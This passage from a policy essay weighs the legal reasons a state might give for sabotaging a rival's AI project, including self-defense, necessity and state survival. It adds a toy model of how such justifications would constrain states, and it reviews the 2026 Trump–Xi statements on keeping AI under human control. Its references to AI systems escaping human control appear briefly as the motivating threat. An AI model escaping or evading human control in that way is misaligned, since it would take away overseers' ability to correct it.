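Self-defense is a particularly poor fit for accidents. If a company lost control of an AI system that then harmed people abroad, its government might have been reckless without attacking anybody. Scher and colleagues nevertheless chose self-defense for their draft treaty. One article of the draft cites Article 51 of the UN Charter as the basis for "Protective Actions" against superintelligence projects, provided the actions are necessary, proportionate and reported by the states that take them. Members would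 at least have agreed to this reading of Article 51 beforehand, but a country outside the treaty would not have.

States already at war can attack data centers on other grounds. On 1 March 2026, drones hit three Amazon data centers in the Gulf. This was the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centers, according to *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. Under the laws of war, a data center can be a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. But those rules don't give a state the right to start a war.

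### Necessity

A state could also admit that it broke a rule and plead necessity. Necessity suits the fear of losing control of AI better than self-defense does, because the state would not have to accuse its rival of planning an attack or doing anything else wrong.

Under Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles, a state can plead necessity only if its act is the sole way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. A state that contributed to the danger cannot use the plea, and no state can use it to excuse a breach of the most basic rules, such as the ban on aggression. On the usual view, the plea therefore cannot excuse bombing. Even if the plea succeeds, the state may still owe compensation for what it destroyed.

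In the leading case on the plea of necessity, Hungary suspended work in 1989 on a dam project it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia on the Danube, and later argued that the project threatened its environment and drinking water. The International Court of Justice rejected the plea in 1997 because the dangers were too uncertain, Hungary could have dealt with them in other ways, and Hungary had helped to create the situation. But the Court also said that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable.

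Although few people would call an AI catastrophe certain, a government could argue that the risk is itself the peril. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. A gun that fires one time in ten is a grave danger to the person it is pointed at. The Commission's commentary gives this argument some support, because it says scientific uncertainty need not defeat the plea if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. The government would then have to show that this particular project, and not AI in general, created the danger.

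The state would also have to show that nothing short of sabotage could help, which is difficult if it has not seriously proposed inspections or a joint halt. The target could say that the sabotage damaged one of its own essential interests. Britain, for example, describes its AI computing infrastructure as "critical strategic assets".

The states most likely to sabotage a rival's AI project may find the rule about contributing to the danger the hardest to meet. The United States and China both have companies racing to build more capable AI. If either state said it had to disrupt the other's project because the race was about to end in disaster, its rival could reply that the state making this claim had helped start the race.

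### When survival is at stake

The broadest reason a state could give is that ordinary legal limits don't apply when its existence is in danger. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice said it could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons in an extreme case of self-defense, when its survival was at stake. One judge wrote that international law could not rightly require a state to commit suicide.

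Dill (2023), in *Threats to state survival as emergencies in international law*, compares two ways domestic law deals with emergencies. In a "subject emergency", someone attacks an individual, who may use force within fixed limits that a court can check afterwards. For instance, a person may not kill fifty bystanders, even if there is no other way to survive. In a "community emergency", the whole political community is in danger, and the law leaves the government to decide what is necessary, on the theory that there will be no law to return to if the community is destroyed.

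Dill finds that international law has features of both. A state may use force in self-defense only after an armed attack, and courts can enforce this limit. The rules on how to fight also bind the state even if it is losing. But in practice, other states and courts mostly let the attacked state decide what it is fighting for, how much force is proportionate overall, and when to stop.

A government that justified sabotaging a rival's AI project as necessary for its survival would be asking others to treat the project as a community emergency from the outset. On Dill's account, the law lets a victim state treat a threat this way only after an armed attack. Dill also defines a threat to a community's survival as an armed threat that endangers many members' lives and the community's cultural, political and legal character. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is an example. A superintelligent system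 might endanger both, but a half-trained model in a data center is not obviously an armed threat.

Supporters of MAIM could answer that this is the gap in the law. The armed attack requirement does not trouble Dill, partly because it is hard to imagine an armed threat that could destroy a state yet be too small to count as an armed attack. But AI might produce a threat that could destroy a state without being armed.

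They would still need evidence that the state's existence was at risk. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* raises the possibility that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence. If a country's submarines could still retaliate, its government would find it hard to claim that a rival's AI project was about to destroy the country. CNAS argues that a state with artificial general intelligence would not automatically become dominant, because it would first have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons or influence.

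The main objection to the survival argument is that acting on it might start a much larger war. Dill thinks courts and governments should not let the victim state decide what is proportionate when the fighting could spread. International law depends on the survival of the international community, not of any one state, so an act that risked nuclear war would be disproportionate even if a state needed it to survive. This is Dill's proposal for how lawyers should apply the rule, not settled law. It would count heavily against bombing data centers in a nuclear-armed country. A government convinced that runaway AI would kill everyone might claim to be protecting the international community, but it would then be weighing one global danger against another, with nobody to check its estimate of either.

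The table sets out what each reason would allow if other states accepted it.

| Reason | Acts it would cover | Acts it would rule out | What it would concede to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sabotage breaks no rule | Spying, and quiet tampering with data or software that causes no physical damage and coerces nobody | Bombing, cyberattacks that wreck equipment, and sabotage meant to force a government to stop its project | The rival may spy on the speaker's laboratories and poison their data in the same way |
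| Countermeasure | Proportionate disruption without force, as far as possible reversible, until the rival stops breaking the law | Bombing, and any sabotage of a project that has broken no obligation | The rival may disrupt the speaker's projects in reply to the speaker's own breaches, such as earlier hacking |
| Anticipatory self-defense | Cyberattacks or bombing needed to prevent an imminent armed attack | Attacking a project only because it might make the rival dominant later | The rival may bomb the speaker's data centers if it faces an imminent attack or, on the wider reading, its last chance to prevent one |
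| Necessity | Sabotage without force, as the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril | Bombing, sabotage while inspections or talks could still work, and any sabotage by a state that helped to create the peril | The rival may sabotage the speaker's project if that project creates such a peril, even if the speaker has done nothing wrong |
| State survival | Whatever the threatened state thinks it needs, including bombing | Almost nothing, or, on Dill's proposal, acts that could set off a war endangering the international community | The rival may decide for itself when the speaker's project threatens its existence, and how to respond |

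## Would giving such a reason narrow the state's later choices?

No government has given any of these five reasons for sabotaging an AI project, so any answer is an inference from other cases. When a government's words did limit it, as Britain's did over cluster munitions, it had made a fairly clear public statement, faced an audience that could punish it, had few other arguments left, and could not hide the facts. AI sabotage differs from EU enlargement and air strikes on all these points, mostly in ways that help the state giving the reason.

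### A public threat and secret attacks

Sabotage that nobody admits is a serious problem for entrapment, because critics can't compare it with the state's published policy. The EU could not have let Poland join in secret, and governments can rarely hide a bombing for long. But if a training run fails after someone tampers with the data, the engineers may not know whether the cause was sabotage or a bug. A state that wants to deter rivals has to publish its policy on sabotage, but it doesn't have to admit to any particular attack. Hendrycks and Khoja see no problem for deterrence here, because a rival that expects sabotage has reason to hold back even if it could never prove who did it.

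Announcing the policy would make the state's attacks harder to deny, though. It would become the first suspect whenever a rival's project failed, even if a bug was the cause. It might then have to admit to some attacks to show that they fitted its rule, or face blame for others it had not carried out. The states behind Stuxnet avoided this partly because they had never publicly claimed a right to sabotage centrifuges.

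### Where is the line?

In 1993 the EU promised that the associated countries "shall become members", and nobody could later dispute whether Hungary was a member. Critics of MAIM doubt that AI development offers a line that clear. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that *Superintelligence Strategy* never precisely defines its red line, although Hendrycks later gave the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney ask which step China should object to if the United States approaches superintelligence gradually.

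Both critiques call this "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps too small for any one of them to clearly cross the line. MIRI expects AI to speed up AI researchers without a sudden jump. A model that is better at programming also helps with AI research, whether or not its developers intended that, so a limit on research ability would also cover a lot of ordinary work.

The word "fully" in Hendrycks's example leaves a large loophole. A laboratory could have one engineer approve each new design and truthfully say that its research was not fully automated. A state could cite that engineer to excuse its own project, then dismiss the equivalent engineer in a rival's laboratory as a formality.

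"Superintelligence" would be an even worse threshold than "AGI". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat tied to a term as empty as "AGI" would not shape what rivals expect. In September 2026 the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Under that usage, existing AI such as a translation app would already meet the threshold.

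Hendrycks and Khoja argue that vague terms can still constrain people. Laws often use words like "reasonable" effectively. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying the threshold, and no rival seems willing to test it. But "reasonable" works in law because a court eventually decides what it means, and no court does that for the United States and China. In the nuclear example, the vagueness restrains America's rivals while leaving America free. A vague sabotage policy would give a state the same benefit, so the wording that best deters rivals may also constrain the state least.

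MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them into large data centers. The institute's draft treaty sets a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which can also be counted. Once a state had named such a number, it would find the number hard to explain away, which may be why it would prefer not to name one.

### Who could punish it, and what else could it say?

In the Iran war, Britain and Spain had some power over the United States because it wanted to use their airfields. A state wouldn't need airfields for hacking, but its allies could still matter if it depended on them for intelligence about the rival's project, or if it also wanted to cut off the rival's chip supply and needed help from the countries that make chipmaking machinery. Those governments could ask for a consistent legal reason before agreeing to help.

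Voters may never hear about a covert attack, so the people best placed to notice a state contradicting its stated reason for one might be engineers. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are under pressure from employees who are said to fear that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. If their government had published a threshold beyond which sabotaging a foreign project was justified, these employees could apply it to their own company, and unlike most critics, they would know the facts. They can't remove a government, but they can resign, talk to reporters or testify to legislators, though nobody knows whether they would.

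Rhetorical coercion also requires that the target run out of acceptable replies. The reluctant EU governments ran out because their membership rested on the same principle that the eastern countries were citing. A state accused of breaking its own rule on AI sabotage could move to another of the five legal reasons, or keep the rule and say this case was special. It could also say that its project was defensive, that its safeguards were better, or that a private company was responsible. Governments have not agreed on what counts as an adequate safeguard, so an accuser would have trouble blocking all these replies.

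### Facts that only spies can see

Campaigners defeated the British government's defense of its cluster shells by counting unexploded bomblets in southern Lebanon, but a critic of AI sabotage would have nothing similar to count. Wildeford and Delaney warn that a state might train models in concealed or widely scattered data centers. Even if it worked in the open, they warn, a rival might misjudge how dangerous the result was. MIRI adds that developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that they can make a model considerably more capable after its main training. A foreign government has to work all this out from a distance, partly by interpreting what the developers tell one another.

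Most of the evidence used to justify an attack would therefore be classified. A state could say that its intelligence showed a project nearing the threshold, and critics would have no way to check. After the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, inspectors found none of the stockpiles the American government had described. But after a successful cyberattack, the suspicious model might no longer exist, and the victim would have its own reasons to keep foreigners from inspecting what was left.

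The same secrecy would help the state if its own project crossed the line. Published safety reports would make this harder to hide, but they have been rare in China. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, apparently all by Chinese developers, in which only 3.6 percent (about 31) came with a safety report from the developer. Chinese companies have recently become more open. Tencent published an 81-page report on its latest model that includes outside evaluations, and DeepSeek commissioned a third party to assess whether one of its systems could escape human control. But these reports cover released models, and a rival government would most fear models that are still in the laboratory.

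Inspections would reveal many of these facts, and supporters of MAIM hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept them. MIRI considers this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line unless it can see whether the rival has crossed it, and it would need inspections to see that. Critics of a state that broke its own rule would have a similar difficulty, because nobody could show that the state had broken the rule until inspectors had access to its laboratories.

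### One rule and three later decisions

Suppose State A declares it lawful to sabotage any AI project that nears a stated threshold without safeguards. State A could word this declaration narrowly or broadly.

In the narrow version, the threshold is AI research in which no human approves the next design, and "safeguards" means outside inspectors have confirmed that the developers can shut the system down. A adds that nothing less would justify an attack. In the broad version, A claims a right to act against any project it judges to be approaching superintelligence without adequate safeguards.

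The toy model from earlier can show how each wording would affect A's later choices. The broad wording loses A some acceptance now (w = 2), and A would lose k = 5 if it later contradicted itself. The value of a forbidden act, g, depends on the act. All the numbers are invented.

A few years later, a company in A crosses the threshold. Carrying on is worth 8 to A, and letting inspectors in would reduce that by 3. Under the narrow wording, A gains 8 − 3 = 5 if it carries on with inspectors, 8 − 5 = 3 if it carries on without them and contradicts itself, and nothing if it stops, so it accepts the inspectors. Fear of contradiction would not make A give up the project, but it could make A adopt a safeguard it would otherwise have skipped. If k were only 1, A would carry on without inspectors. Under the broad wording, A judges its own safeguards adequate and carries on without inspectors.

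A then wants to disrupt a smaller foreign project that is well short of the threshold, which would be worth g = 3. Under the broad wording, it can do so without contradicting itself. Under the narrow wording, an open attack would bring a penalty of 5, so A holds back. But if it could attack secretly with a 30 percent chance of exposure, the expected penalty would be 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, and A would attack. Assuming that a secret attack works as well as an open one, it stops being worthwhile only when the chance of exposure exceeds 60 percent. A might also claim to have secret evidence that the project was further along than it looked, which stretches the rule without openly breaking it.

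Finally, an ally, State C, invokes the same rule and asks A to support sabotaging a third country's project. A thinks the attack could start a wider conflict and expects to lose 4 by supporting it. Under the narrow wording, A can ask for evidence and refuse on principle if the project falls short of the threshold. If the evidence is good, A has to support C or contradict itself. Under the broad wording, C can reply that it has as much right as A to judge for itself. A would lose 5 by admitting that the rule was meant only for A, so it supports C and loses 4 instead.

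| What happens | Under the narrow wording | Under the broad wording |
|---|---|---|
| A's own project crosses the threshold | A accepts inspectors if they cost it less than a contradiction | A calls its own safeguards adequate |
| A wants to hit a lesser project | A holds back, unless it can act secretly or stretch the facts | A attacks without contradicting itself |
| An ally wants to act under A's rule | A can refuse if the project falls short of the threshold | A has no principled ground for refusing |

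The broad wording is therefore less useful to A than it looks, because it gives A no way to restrain its friends. The United States was in roughly this position in 2018, when Turkey used a similar self-defense argument to justify attacking America's Kurdish partners in Syria.

The possibility of secrecy also changes which wording A would choose. If A expects to lose only 1.5 by secretly breaking a narrow rule, but would lose 2 now by choosing the broad one, it does better with the narrow rule even if it is certain that it will want to break it. A state that plans to act covertly can therefore accept a strict public rule. If a government published a narrow doctrine on AI sabotage, that alone would be poor evidence that it meant to follow the doctrine.

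### Data centers on both sides

Rivals might restrain A more effectively than any audience could, because A has data centers too. Hendrycks and Khoja write that the largest data centers are too big and hot to put underground easily, and they call security at most laboratories "remarkably lax". They also write that most leading AI companies plan for AI systems to take over AI research, and quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI on the advantages both men expect from this.

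If the United States adopted Hendrycks and Khoja's red line, the line would also cover projects that American companies are planning. China could cite the American rule to justify sabotaging those projects, perhaps before any Chinese project had got that far. Even America's allies would have grounds for concern, since Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state that lost control of such a project would endanger its friends too.

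Noel Dorr made the same kind of argument to Israel in 1981, but Israel could safely ignore it because Iraq had little prospect of destroying Israel's own reactor. The United States and China, by contrast, can each attack the other's computers. A state could try to avoid this problem by fortifying its data centers, but that takes time and money it could have spent on research. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that if a state hardens its project and refuses inspections and talks, others will have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions. If the American government had endorsed their argument, it would find it hard to object when China drew that conclusion about fortified American data centers.

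In the toy model, reciprocity adds to the expected loss from the broad wording. Take a state that sees an 80 percent chance that it will want to hit a lesser project (q = 0.8) and that cannot act secretly. Its expected loss is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 with the narrow wording and 2 with the broad one, so it picks the broad one. Now suppose that a successful attack on its own data centers would mean a loss of 10, and that the broad wording makes such an attack 10 percentage points more likely. The expected loss from the broad wording rises to 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3, so the state chooses the narrow wording and later holds back. With these numbers, any increase above 4 percentage points would change its choice.

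A's words matter only if they make an attack on A more likely by making it easier for a rival to justify. A sufficiently frightened rival will attack whatever A has said, and A's fear of that attack is ordinary deterrence, which has nothing to do with legal reasons. A's words might still make a difference, because if Chow and Levin's findings on whataboutism apply here, China could expect milder sanctions for an attack permitted by a rule the United States had itself stated. But nobody has measured how much this would change a government's decision to attack.

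The historical evidence is mixed at best. Over Cuba in 1962 and again over Stuxnet, American officials' fear that other states would copy them changed what they said more than what they did. That fear would probably have the same effect with AI. It could persuade a state to give a narrow reason or to say nothing, but it would limit the state's later choices only if the state gave the narrow reason and could not secretly act outside it.

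### If the norms shift

Supporters of MAIM do not expect the need for legal reasons to be a major obstacle. Hendrycks and Khoja predict that once security officials understand superintelligence, norms will become more accepting of attempts to disrupt it, and that "it will not be difficult" for states to justify such attempts to foreign governments and their own people. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

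If they are right, w falls toward zero. A state would lose no acceptance by giving the broad reason, so it would have little cause to settle for a narrow one and would never need to contradict itself. The comparison with 1930 shows that norms about weapons can change a great deal, but not that they will change in this direction. The mild Western reaction to the 2026 attack on Iran is somewhat better evidence, although most of those governments avoided the legal argument rather than endorsing it.

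If norms shifted to excuse A's sabotage, A could give the broad reason without limiting its later choices, but its own data centers would be more exposed because the same norms would excuse sabotage of them. Which effect is larger probably depends on who is ahead, since the country with the leading project has more to lose from a permissive norm and a country far behind has more to gain. This suggests that the United States should be warier of a broad doctrine than Russia, but this too is an inference, and American governments have often assumed that other countries would not manage to copy them.

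Hendrycks and Khoja also expect powerful states to see a rival's sole access to superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. This forecast undermines the argument from reciprocity. If China would attack an American superintelligence project whatever Washington had said, the United States gains no safety by avoiding a broad legal theory. The forecast also implies that g would be larger than any plausible k in the cases MAIM mainly concerns, so a government would contradict itself with little hesitation.

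A stated reason would therefore be most likely to restrain a state over lesser projects, where its survival is not at stake, and only when the state could not expect to act in secret. It might also push the state to add safeguards to its own project. These conclusions come from an invented model and from cases on other subjects, and a single real crisis could overturn them.

### Human control, in several versions

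The closest thing to a real test is a set of statements made after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Both governments spoke of human control over AI, but they described different commitments. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Thorbecke notes that Trump said both leaders saw a need for "joint guardrails", but Trump did not describe them.

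The next day the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further. In a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes the agreement in three ways. Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved. Thorbecke calls the ban on autonomy in major actions the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation. Xinhua does not mention military use, and presents Xi's remark as something the two countries should do, not something they had agreed. In Xinhua's Chinese text, Trump talks about "super intelligence" and Xi about "artificial intelligence", two months after the White House said that they had settled on one term.

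None of these versions would rule out much sabotage. A general could approve a cyber campaign and then let AI agents choose which data centers to disrupt for the next month, and a human would still have been involved in launching it. An attack on a single training run might not count as a major action. Only the demand for humans in "any" military decision would be strict, and Bessent replaced it with something weaker in the same interview.

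The statements would not create a legal obligation under the test the International Court of Justice applied to France's promise on nuclear tests, because their terms are not clear and specific. They look more like Chile's repeated statements that it was willing to talk to Bolivia. By early December, there was no sign that political pressure from the statements had made either government give up anything, but a little over two weeks is far too short to tell. Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement on military AI. In the same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, which did not contradict anything Bessent had described.

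Trump's statements suggest that such words are easy to revise. Before a summit in September, he said he wanted to leave the subject of U.S.-China AI guardrails "exactly where it is", and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). By November he wanted joint guardrails, but on the day of the Shenzhen meeting he also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump could deny that these positions conflict, since guardrails between two countries need not be global rules, so an opponent who wanted to trap him would first have to establish what he had promised.

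Words this vague may be more useful for justifying sabotage than for preventing it, because a government could invoke them without showing that the other had crossed an agreed line. If a Chinese laboratory handed its research over to AI systems, an American official could quote Xi's sentence and argue that the project was no longer under human control. China could say the same of an American company, and add that Washington had also called for guardrails.

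The two governments have forums in which they could be more specific. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. As of late November, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). If they agreed, for example, that a named officer must approve each cyberattack on the other's data centers and record the decision, each government would at least have made a promise that it could later be caught breaking.
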